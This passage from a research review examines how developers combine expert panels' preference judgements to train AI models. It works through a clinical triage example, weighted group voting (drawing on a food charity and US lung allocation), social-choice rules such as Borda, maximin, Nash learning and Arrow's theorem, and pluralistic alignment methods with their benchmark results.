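A case with η = 5 shows why part of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20 of 100 patients need one particular response, which is worth 1 to them, while the other responses are worth nothing. For the remaining 80, that response is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.1. The 20 nearly always choose that response and the 80 choose it 38% of the time, so it wins about 50% of its comparisons. Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, it would look no better than the others, although its average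 utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

Pooling can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to where it started, as it normally does. For example, nearly every comparison might involve a popular response that the model hardly ever writes. Training cannot make that response common, so it can only favour one of two others. Most people get some value from the first and none from the second, but a tiny minority values the second very highly. The first almost always loses to the popular response, while the second wins votes from the minority and so gets the higher score. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with η. It has no upper limit if the developer can pair responses in any pattern.

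These results describe the worst case, and the exponential result applies only when panel members compare responses very different from those the model normally writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooling can be when the compared responses match the model's usual ones. Nobody knows what value of η would suit a clinical panel, but asking members the same question more than once would help to estimate it.

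Aouad and colleagues estimated the loss in a more ordinary setting. They used 200 "digital twins", AI personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate each persona's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the pooled reward ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the personas' true average utility. The researchers' replacement method reduced this to less than 8%. The personas' preferences were fairly similar, and the answers came from a dataset about helpfulness, so the error could be larger on questions that divide doctors. Simulated people may also disagree less than real ones.

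A result that is good on average can still be bad for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. A rule that achieves the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole produced an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. Some of the loss therefore comes from giving everyone the same answer, and no single reward can avoid that part. Giving different groups different answers would not help with the evacuation flight, which has only one seat.

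### The case for pooling

Pooling is simple because the developer trains and checks only one reward model. It works even when each person makes only one comparison, and it protects panel members' privacy.

Pooling all judgements into one reward works well when people mostly agree. If all 11 members of the triage panel put the same response first, the Borda and majority rules would both choose it. Halpern and colleagues accept that standard methods have succeeded on tasks with broad agreement. A developer could reasonably pool judgements about drug doses but treat judgements about forced feeding differently.

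Broad acceptability is also a reasonable aim for a model that a whole hospital will use. A doctor who disagrees with a compromise can usually work with it, but majority rule would choose response A, which five of the 11 panel members consider the worst available.

The welfare results count against pooling only if average utility is the right standard. That standard is easiest to accept when people are judging outcomes that affect them, like the students who need grants. Clinicians and aid workers judge on behalf of others, and feeling strongly about the worst-off patient doesn't make a humanitarian worker more likely to be right. A panel that believes in helping people according to need might also reject any standard that lets many small benefits outweigh one person's urgent need.

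Finally, part of the problem is the data, because any other rule would face the same unavoidable loss if it had only one anonymous comparison from each person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to work out the mix of preferences in a population, as long as the developer keeps each person's answers together. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. The triage panel's full rankings already link each member's answers, but the developer loses that link by splitting the rankings into 33 separate comparisons.

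## Giving groups explicit weights and using other aggregation rules

When a developer pools judgements, a profession's influence depends on how many of its members take part and how many comparisons they complete. The developer could instead give each group a fixed share of influence, or weight, whatever its size. It could also choose an aggregation rule deliberately instead of getting the Borda count by default. A food charity and the American organ transplant system have made well-documented attempts to do such things.

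### A food charity whose stakeholders voted

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers used to choose the recipient of each donation, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers who deliver it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors helped build an algorithm that balances need against distance.

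Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in such things as travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's answers:

score of an organisation = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + …

Each participant had their own βs, whereas a pooled reward model has one set of scores for everyone. Fifteen participants also wrote explicit rules by giving points to each factor. After seeing how both models worked, ten chose the model learned from their comparisons as the better representation of their views, and five chose their own rules. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted about 83% of people's choices on average and the explicit rules about 78%.

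How the researchers asked about priorities could change people's answers. One staff member's explicit rules favoured poor areas, but she emphasised travel time when making comparisons because they reminded her of her daily work. A shelter director kept his explicit rules, though they predicted his choices less well (76% against 90%), because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A practitioner interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said that many participants in a resource-allocation project ended up with very different priorities from those they started with.

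Lee and colleagues let the participants decide how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles, and the researchers used the average of the participants' proposals.

| Group | Participants | Share by headcount | Voting power | Votes per participant, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
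| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Nearly everyone gave staff the most power because staff run the service and know it best. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least, because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building. So people do not always claim as much power as they can, at least when the stakes for them are low. But only two of the six donors completed every session. The people who eat the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent their interests.

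When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. Individual models make mistakes, but Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, explains in a lecture that these are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose Borda scores are far enough apart. A dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations, with each group's average ranking of them, and makes the final choice.

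The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the dispatchers' actual decisions, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20% of them under the algorithm, compared with 5% under the dispatchers. The typical donation also went to a poorer area, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

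These gains don't show that participation or the chosen weights improved the allocation. The dispatchers had tended to pick organisations they remembered, so almost any systematic rule might have spread the food more evenly. Lee and colleagues did not test an algorithm designed by staff alone or one with equal group weights. The test was also a simulation, so it couldn't show whether dispatchers would follow the recommendations.

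Participants said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it, but one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. All the participants chose to take part, and the study had no comparison group that had an algorithm imposed on it.

The participants all wanted shorter journeys and priority for poorer areas, and disagreed mainly about how much weight to give each. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data. The triage panel's members want different patients to get the seat. This is a harder kind of conflict, and Lee and colleagues say their method has not yet been tested on it.

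### Weighing criteria for lung transplants

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, decided to replace its categories of lung patients with a single score. It asked patients, professionals and the public how much each part of the score should count. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or recipients' relatives.

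Participants compared criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The Analytic Hierarchy Process converts such answers into weights. With only two criteria, a rating of 3 would give the more important one a weight of 75% and the other 25%. The OPTN exercise needed both these criterion weights, which determine how much a criterion such as urgency counts, and group weights, which determine how much the answers of patients or surgeons count.

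Alcorn presented the results by headcount and also with six groups weighted equally, because hospital professionals dominated the headcount. When groups are weighted equally, the way they are defined helps determine how much influence each participant has. Equal weighting reduced the patients' share of influence from 31% to 17%. Four of the six groups consisted of professionals, including separate groups for tissue-matching specialists and for staff of the organisations that recover organs. The four smallest groups contained a quarter of the participants but received two-thirds of the influence.

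The OPTN's lung committee also did the exercise. The table compares the committee's final answers, as OPTN (2021) reported them, with the community's answers when each group has equal weight.

| Criterion | Community | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 18% | 29% |
| Survival after the transplant | 19% | 13% |
| Biology that makes a match harder to find | 18% | 17% |
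| Being under 18 | 22% | 31% |
| Having been a living organ donor | 11% | 4% |
| Efficient placement, such as a short distance | 10% | 6% |

The community's figures add up to 98%, presumably because of rounding. The community valued urgency and survival about equally, while the committee gave urgency more than twice as much weight. OPTN's *Request for Feedback* had explained that the committee would construct the weights. According to a meeting summary from OPTN (2020), committee members reviewed the community's ranking before repeating the exercise themselves. The committee then requested simulations of four sets of weights, one of which raised placement efficiency from 6% to 40%. Patients could therefore influence the committee but had no fixed share of the decision.

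In a separate question about only urgency and survival, hospital professionals gave urgency a weight of 56% and the general public gave it 36%. In the earlier survey, by contrast, lay people favoured treating the sickest first and general practitioners gave more importance to prognosis. The questions were different and few members of the public took part in the lung exercise, so neither result settles what each group believes. But a developer who gives clinicians extra weight to favour patients with a good prognosis may end up favouring the most urgent cases instead.

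The lung exercise also shows that a criterion's weight can be misleading without its scale. An analysis of the old policy gave distance a weight of 81%, but it had compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, the weight was far smaller, though still the largest of any criterion. A developer who publishes weights for a triage model should therefore publish the range over which each criterion varies.

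### Group weights in the evacuation case

The triage panel can use group weights with the same Borda points as before: two for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. The formula for a response's score is

score = sum over groups of (group weight × average points from that group)

The clinicians rank the responses A, B, C, the ethicists B, C, A and the humanitarian workers C, B, A. The results for four sets of weights are:

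| Clinicians / ethicists / humanitarian workers | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 27% / 18% (by headcount) | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.64 | B |
| One-third each | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | B |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.40 | C |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.30 | A |

A developer can get any of the three answers by choosing suitable weights, which is a good reason to fix them before seeing the panel's rankings. But the exact numbers matter less than the table might suggest, because each answer wins across a range of weights. C wins only if the humanitarian workers have more than half the total weight. A wins only if the clinicians' weight exceeds one-half plus half the ethicists' weight. B wins otherwise, so people who disagree about whether ethicists should have 20% or 40% of the weight may not need to agree. A developer could check whether such disagreements change the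 result in a sample of cases before asking anyone to negotiate over percentages.

To use group weights in training, the developer has to record which group made each comparison and multiply that comparison's contribution to the loss by

group weight ÷ number of comparisons from the group

When each group has a fixed weight, inviting more clinicians gives a better estimate of what clinicians think without increasing their influence as a group. If the groups are weighted equally, each comparison from a humanitarian worker counts three times as much as one from a clinician, because the two humanitarian workers supply six comparisons and the six clinicians supply 18.

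Large weights on small groups make the result less reliable. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample as 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the weight. If the two humanitarian workers together have 60% of the weight, each has a 30% share, and the panel of 11 is only about as informative as five people with equal shares. If one of the two humanitarian workers has unusual views, the model will learn those views. Recruiting more humanitarian workers would fix this problem, which weighting alone cannot solve.

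### Who may set the weights

Developers still assign power to professions when they leave out explicit weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but point out that pooled training already sets weights through the choice of who labels the data. People can see an explicit weight, however, and object to it. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* makes a similar case for the composite score, which shows how criteria are weighed against each other.

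A group may have a claim to be heard because it has relevant knowledge or because it is affected, which also suggests giving it different weights on different questions. Clinicians could have most of the weight on whether a patient would survive the flight, and patients and aid recipients could have much more on whether survival should decide who goes. The lung score already partly separates clinical questions from questions of value, since clinical data help determine how a patient scores on each criterion, while the weights between criteria express values. UNOS, the non-profit that worked on the new system, describes separating clinical from ethical decisions as one of its aims. If each profession had a single weight for all questions, clinicians' medical knowledge would again increase their influence over values.

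If the panel chooses the weights, there must also be a rule for how much each member's opinion about them counts. The food charity's researchers gave every participant an equal say, which caused little trouble because the answers were similar. A triage panel may disagree more. If each profession argued that it deserved the most influence, an equal say for every member would favour the clinicians because they are more numerous, which is the advantage that group weights were meant to remove.

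An outside body could set the weights instead. The OPTN's committee works under federal law, publishes proposals and must invite comments on them, which gives it some authority to settle a dispute that the participants could not. An AI company has no comparable mandate to decide how much a nurse's view should count relative to a refugee's. It could ask a hospital or aid organisation to set the weights for that organisation's staff and patients, although the organisation may have its own interests.

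### Protecting the least satisfied group

Changing the rule can matter as much as changing the weights. The table shows what four rules would do in the evacuation case.

| Rule | Counting each member equally | Counting each group equally |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | B |
| Best result for the least satisfied group | Does not apply | B |
| Nash learning | A | B |
| Follow a member chosen at random | A 55%, B 27%, C 18% | One-third each |

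The second rule, maximin, ignores the average and chooses the response whose lowest group score is highest:

chosen response = the x that maximises the minimum over groups g of Sg(x)

Here Sg(x) is the average number of points that group g gives response x. Response A scores 2, 0 and 0 with the three groups, B scores 1, 2 and 1, and C scores 0, 1 and 2. The lowest score is 0 for A and C but 1 for B, so B wins.

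Maximin protects the group that likes the result least, which is not the same as protecting the worst-off patient. In this case it rejects response C, which would give that patient the seat, because the clinicians rank C last. If patients are not on the panel, maximin does not directly protect them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a more flexible version, in which a developer maximises average welfare but sets a minimum for each person or group:

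maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with Uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i

U is the welfare of a person or group under the trained model, w is the weight given to that person or group, and b is the minimum welfare. One natural minimum is the welfare people would get if the model chose at random. In the evacuation case, a random choice would give each group one point on average, and only response B leaves no group below that. Raising the minimum as far as everyone's preferences allow gives the maximin rule again.

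The solution is the same as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The developer chooses the level of protection, and people's preferences determine how much extra weight that requires. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot responses, nobody fell below the minimum. Pooled training and simple maximisation of average welfare both left some people worse off than random choice would have. The protection reduced average welfare, and most of the reduction came from accommodating a small number of people.

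Using the minimum can thus give a few people with extreme views a near-veto. It also requires comparing how satisfied different groups are. Using Borda points assumes that moving from last choice to first matters equally to clinicians and humanitarian workers, which may be false. Better data would help, but Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison from each person is generally not enough to determine which of two responses a more egalitarian rule should rank higher.

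### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning drops the single scale of rewards and works directly with the share of people who prefer one response to another. It treats training as a game between two policies, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each response. Halpern and colleagues give the formula as

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

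P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from policy π to one from a rival policy π′. The best policy has a probability of at least one half against every rival. Developers approximate this policy by training a model against versions of itself.

If one response beats every other by majority, a policy trained with Nash learning always gives that response. On the triage panel that response is A, so the policy would always recommend the patient with the most to gain. With equal group weights, B beats each of the others by two-thirds to one-third, so the policy would give B instead. A developer using Nash learning therefore still has to decide how much each group should count. A profession with more than half the weight would decide every question on which its members agreed.

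The method differs more from ordinary voting when majority preferences are circular. Suppose the humanitarian workers ranked the responses C, A, B, and the groups had equal weights. Two-thirds of the weight would favour A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. If the model always gave the same response, two-thirds of the weight would favour a different one. A model trained with Nash learning would give each response one-third of the time, and this mixture would tie with any alternative.

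The mixture preserves some of the disagreement, but two field hospitals with identical patients could get different recommendations by chance. Some people would consider that a fair lottery. Others would say staff should at least know it is a lottery, which they wouldn't learn from a confident answer.

Nash learning has an advantage over pooling when the developer knows little about how strongly people feel. According to Halpern and colleagues, if each person supplies one comparison and chooses reliably, Nash learning's worst-case loss of average welfare is about as small as any method can achieve. This remains true when the developer limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the result, though adding near-copies can.

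### Rules that resist strategic answers

A panel member who understands the Borda count may be tempted to lie. The three clinicians, for example, could make A win by falsely ranking B last. Group weights can remove this particular temptation. If the groups have equal weight, A's score stays at 0.67 wherever the clinicians rank B, because no other group gives A any points. If three clinicians lied, B and C would tie at 1.17, and if all six lied, C would win.

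A rule is strategyproof if no member can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others say:

u(result if she is honest) ≥ u(result if she gives any other answer)

Here u measures how much she truly values each result. The simplest example is to pick a panel member at random and follow her first choice, a rule with the unfortunate name of random dictatorship. It gives response x with probability

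P(x) = sum of λₙ over the members n who rank x first

where λₙ is the chance of picking member n. Lying is pointless because a member's answer matters only if the rule picks her, and then she wants it to follow her real preference. The developer has to fix the chances before anyone answers, and can give each group any total it likes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their setting, one model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery or come as close to it as the developer wants.

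Another way is to vote separately on each choice between two responses, using a rule in which extra support for a response can never hurt it. The rule counts only which response a member prefers, so she gains nothing by exaggerating how much she cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this works when the model's task is a series of choices between two options and people's preferences follow a simple weighted formula. With three or more responses and no such restrictions, classical results show that few rules work besides random dictatorship, in which one member chosen at random decides.

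Securing honest answers this way can lead to a worse outcome, because a random member's first choice may not be the compromise that everyone could accept. Nobody on the triage panel ranks B last, but random dictatorship by headcount would select it only 27% of the time. In the worst case, there is no limit to the proportion of welfare the rule can lose, for instance when most people slightly prefer an option that seriously harms a few. The loss was limited in the kidney, food, trolley and chatbot data that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined.

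A panel may not need such a strong guarantee. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody could benefit from lying to the food charity's algorithm, because each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is convincing when someone is trying to win a particular donation, but less convincing when they want to tilt every decision the same way, as the director of a large shelter might by always exaggerating the importance of size.

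When a panel has to choose a number, taking the median of its members' proposals is a simple way to limit the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five members think clinicians should have 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the weight. If the last member says 100% instead, the average rises from 40% to 48%, but the median stays at 40%. The food charity's researchers averaged the proposed weights, so exaggeration could have worked, although there is no evidence that anybody tried it. Medians for several groups may not add up to 100%, and adjusting them to fit can bring back a little of the incentive to exaggerate.

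### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule can have every property one might reasonably want. Suppose there are at least three responses and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that the rule cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

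- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why adding a paraphrase of A could change the order of A and B. Giving groups different weights does not fix this, because a weighted Borda count breaks the same condition. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it sometimes produces a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) instead of a ranking.

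Arrow's theorem does not show that every rule is equally bad or that combining people's values is impossible. Developers can choose which condition to give up, and may decide that letting other responses somewhat affect how two responses are ranked is a minor drawback if the rule produces a compromise. Majority voting has none of these problems when there are only two responses.

The theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but a real panel's disagreements may follow a simpler pattern. When an odd number of people rank three responses, majority preferences cannot form a circle if there is one response that nobody ranks last. Nobody on the triage panel ranks B last, and majority voting by headcount produces the consistent ranking A, B, C. The circle in the Nash learning example appeared only when the humanitarian workers moved B to last place.

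Arrow's result is also limited to rules that use only rankings. A developer who also knows how strongly people feel has more options, provided that strength of feeling can be compared between people. A model also only has to answer, not rank every response, and it can give different responses with different probabilities, as in Nash learning. Such rules have their own limits, including that few are strategyproof, but those limits come from other theorems.

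### When none of the options is acceptable

All these rules start from a list of options that somebody else has written. Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that this makes rankings a poor way for people to influence algorithms that distribute scarce resources. Their example is San Francisco's public schools, which from 2011 used an algorithm to assign children according to their families' ranked preferences. The district hoped this would make access fairer and classrooms more diverse. In 2018 it voted to redesign the system because neither had happened.

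The algorithm was designed to give families the schools they asked for, but their lists reflected practical constraints as well as what they valued. Parents had to research up to 72 elementary schools, which favoured parents with time to visit them. A family without a car might rank a nearby school first because no bus went to a better one. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, and parents could not express that demand by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

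Participants in the lung exercise ran into the same problem. They could change the weight of every criterion on the list but could not add one. Some said one year was too short for judging survival after a transplant. One objected to choosing between urgency and survival at all, saying that what mattered was how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one. A meeting summary from OPTN (2020) records interest in adding longer survival and quality of life to a future exercise, but one attendee warned that existing data made quality of life hard to predict.

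Robertson and Salehi still see value in collecting people's preferences. They cite the food charity as a case where this can build trust, because the participants had fairly equal power and resources. The charity's researchers had also drawn their list of factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders, so people had some say in what they were asked. For school assignment, Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weigh features such as distance or language programmes instead of ranking whole schools, and discuss which features belong on the list.

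AI might help widen the options. Procaccia describes generative social choice, in which a language model reads people's survey responses and writes new statements for them to consider. For a chosen group and a number r, it looks for the statement that maximises the rth-highest level of satisfaction in the group, so that at least r people are reasonably happy with it. On the triage panel, with r set at eight, the model might propose giving the seat to the patient with the most to gain only if a second flight is due the next day. The panel would still have to confirm that it liked the proposal, since the model's predictions of people's reactions can be wrong.

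A new statement can't help if people object to something outside the model's control. Aid recipients might think the real injustice is having only one seat. If the developer asks them to rank A, B and C, their answers will count as support for whichever response they dislike least.

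## Training a model to keep the disagreement

Most aggregation rules pick one winner, and training then makes the winning response more likely for everyone. A developer who thinks doctors on both sides of the feeding-tube case are reasonable may not want to pick a winner. Pluralistic alignment means training a model to represent several reasonable views instead of one aggregate view. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this but have mostly tested them on small models, using opinion surveys and AI-written lists of values rather than the judgements of expert panels.

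### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three forms of pluralism. One is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. Such a model presents every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

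Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective that someone specifies, such as a set of values or the outlook of a group. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as a chosen population does:

P(model gives answer y to question x) ≈ share of the population that gives answer y to question x

The table shows what each form might produce in the case of the woman with anorexia.

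| Form | Response |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Some doctors would insert the tube, because her illness may be distorting her judgement. Others would respect her refusal, monitor her closely and keep talking to her." |
| Steerable, with an instruction to put autonomy first | "If she understands the danger, do not insert the tube against her will." |
| Distributional, matched to evenly divided doctors | Half of all responses recommend the tube and half recommend respecting her refusal |

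These forms can conflict. The distributional model preserves the doctors' split across thousands of responses, but someone who reads one response sees only one side. The Overton model shows every reader both sides, but not whether doctors are split 50-50 or 95-5. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this can create a false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

A developer also has to decide whose views the model should represent, since Kohane reported that doctors' priorities vary by region. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that a model can match the overall split of opinion and still misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose 80% of doctors in one country would insert the tube, 20% in another would, and the countries count equally. A model that gave each country the other's answers would still match the combined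 50-50 split.

Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects. Under their criteria, none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. A developer therefore has little evidence on whether an Overton-pluralistic answer would include the views humanitarian workers hold.

### Training on the spread of verdicts

Ordinary post-training seems to make models worse at matching the mix of answers a population gives. Researchers measure the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and, in its base-2 version, 1 when they share no answers. A model that always recommended the tube would be 0.56 away from a group of doctors who were evenly divided. When Sorensen and colleagues compared models with Americans' answers to survey questions, the distance for Google's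 Gemma-7B was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 afterwards. The distance also rose for nearly all the other models they tested.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, 2024) offers a more favourable interpretation. Post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer responses, each covering points that the original model would have spread over several. On this view, much of the diversity that used to appear across responses now appears within each one. That may be true of how a model discusses a case but not of what it recommends. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually covered both sides of a case and then gave the same advice every time, even where physicians disagreed.

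The most direct way to keep the split is to train on the distribution of labels instead of the majority's label. Suppose 60% of a panel would insert the tube. For a case with two possible answers, the loss is

loss = −p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

where p is the share of the panel that chose the tube and q is the model's probability of choosing it. The loss is smallest when q equals p, so the model learns to choose the tube 60% of the time. If the developer first replaced everyone's verdicts with the majority's, p would become 1 and training would push q towards 1 as well.

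This method needs several verdicts on each case but no record of who gave them. Two graders, the usual number for a HealthBench case, can only produce a share of 0%, 50% or 100%. The shares also don't show who disagrees. For example, the 55% of the evacuation panel who prefer response A to response C are all clinicians.

Reinforcement learning can later erase the disagreement a model has learned, since training that pushes hard towards higher rewards can turn a 60-40 split into the same advice almost every time. The developer has to either preserve the proportions in the finished model's answers or report the predicted share. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied the raters, the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training method, and found that these choices changed the trained model's behaviour.

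### Predicting each panel member's verdict

In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each person who labelled the data would judge a new item. The user then specifies a jury, for example by stating how many members should come from each group. The system draws labellers who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines them.

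A jury with the same make-up as the evacuation panel would prefer response A to response C by 6 votes to 5. A jury with four votes from each profession would prefer C by 8 to 4. But the panel has only two humanitarian workers, so the system would have to count each of them twice, and the second jury would look more broadly based than it was. Choosing a jury works like weighting the groups, except that the user can change the jury after training and see who dissents.

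The user also needs a rule for combining the jurors' views. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules with one adjustable setting, α, for jurors who give numerical scores:

combined score = (average of each juror's score^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and at α = 1 it gives the geometric mean. As α rises, low scores count for more, until at infinity the rule becomes maximin. Suppose two jurors give one response scores of 9 and 1 and another response scores of 4 and 4. The first response ranks higher at α = 0, by 5 to 4, and the second ranks higher at α = 1, by 4 to 3.

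The developer has to record who made each judgement and collect many judgements from each person. For the food charity, 40 to 50 answers per person were enough because its choices varied along a few known factors, but a similar number was barely enough for VALUEPRISM's more varied cases. Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping similar people to reduce the data needed, though this loses some of the individual differences that jury learning is meant to preserve.

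Predicting each panel member's judgements makes it harder to keep a small panel anonymous and raises a question of consent. A humanitarian worker who agreed to rank three responses hasn't necessarily agreed to have a model's predictions counted as her votes on cases she has never seen.

### Separate models for groups, roles and values

A developer with less data can train a separate reward model for each group. The 18 comparisons from clinicians would train one model, the nine from ethicists another and the six from humanitarian workers a third. Each comparison then needs a label for the person's group but not their name. Six comparisons from two people are too few to represent a profession, and dividing the data makes every group's estimate less reliable than a pooled one. Each model also averages the disagreements within its group, so the clinicians' model would still combine the views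 of a physician who gives great weight to autonomy with those of one who gives it little.

Modular Pluralism, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues developed in 2024, trains a separate language model for each of several communities. Each of these models generates a comment on a question, and a main model summarises the comments, picks the most relevant one or averages the answers, depending on the form of pluralism required. Group Preference Optimization instead trains one system to adapt to a group from a few examples of its preferences. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) credits this method with greatly reducing the cost of keeping separate models for many populations.

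Developers can also describe a perspective to a model without training anything on a group's judgements. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces EthosAgents, in which one AI model generates six characters for each health question. Each character has a core value, an ethical framework, a duty, an emotion and a role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and represents public health systems. A model writes a comment from each character's point of view, and the main model uses the comments in the same ways as in Modular Pluralism.

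Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, work with values instead of characters. Their system selects the six most relevant values from a pool of 31, including benevolence, tradition, karma and several moral theories. It then changes the model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text:

new activation = old activation + λ × direction for the value

The researchers find the direction by comparing activations from texts that express the value with activations from texts that don't. The setting λ controls the strength of the push towards the value. The system writes a separate comment for each value, because pushing a model towards several conflicting values at once weakens them all and makes its behaviour unstable.

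The four approaches need different records from a panel.

| Method | What the developer has to collect |
|---|---|
| Label distributions | Several verdicts on each case, which can be anonymous |
| Jury learning | Many verdicts from each person, with a record of who gave them |
| Group reward models | Enough comparisons from each group, each labelled by group |
| Stated roles or values | Nothing from the panel to run the method, but members' answers to check whether it represents them |

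The last method is the cheapest and the easiest to mistake for consulting real people. EthosAgents can produce a fluent comment in the voice of a nurse even if no nurse has ever contributed to the system.

### Results on health questions

The main health benchmark for pluralism is *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), which has 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions assembled from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. It tests all three forms of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, a separate language model checks how many of the values listed for a situation appear in an answer. The values listed for "Abstain from vaccination" are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.

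The table shows the average percentage of listed values that different methods covered, for the seven main models that all three research teams used.

| Main model | No special instruction | Instruction to be pluralistic | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
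| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

The newer methods compare well with Modular Pluralism but less well with a simple instruction, which the main comparisons for EthosAgents and VISPA left out. VISPA beats the instruction on all seven models, but by only two or three percentage points on five of them. EthosAgents beats the instruction on three models and does worse on four. The best result in the table still misses more than half of the listed values.

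Modular Pluralism seems to lose many of the values when it combines the comments. Shetty and colleagues found that the community models' comments together covered about 48% of the values, while the final answers covered 15–25%. A developer could therefore collect views from every profession and still lose most of them in the summary.

Part of the difference may come from the measure, which, like rubrics, favours long answers. The checker works sentence by sentence, so an answer that packs several arguments into one sentence may get less credit. Gemma-7B's answers averaged about 17 sentences with no special instruction and nine under Modular Pluralism.

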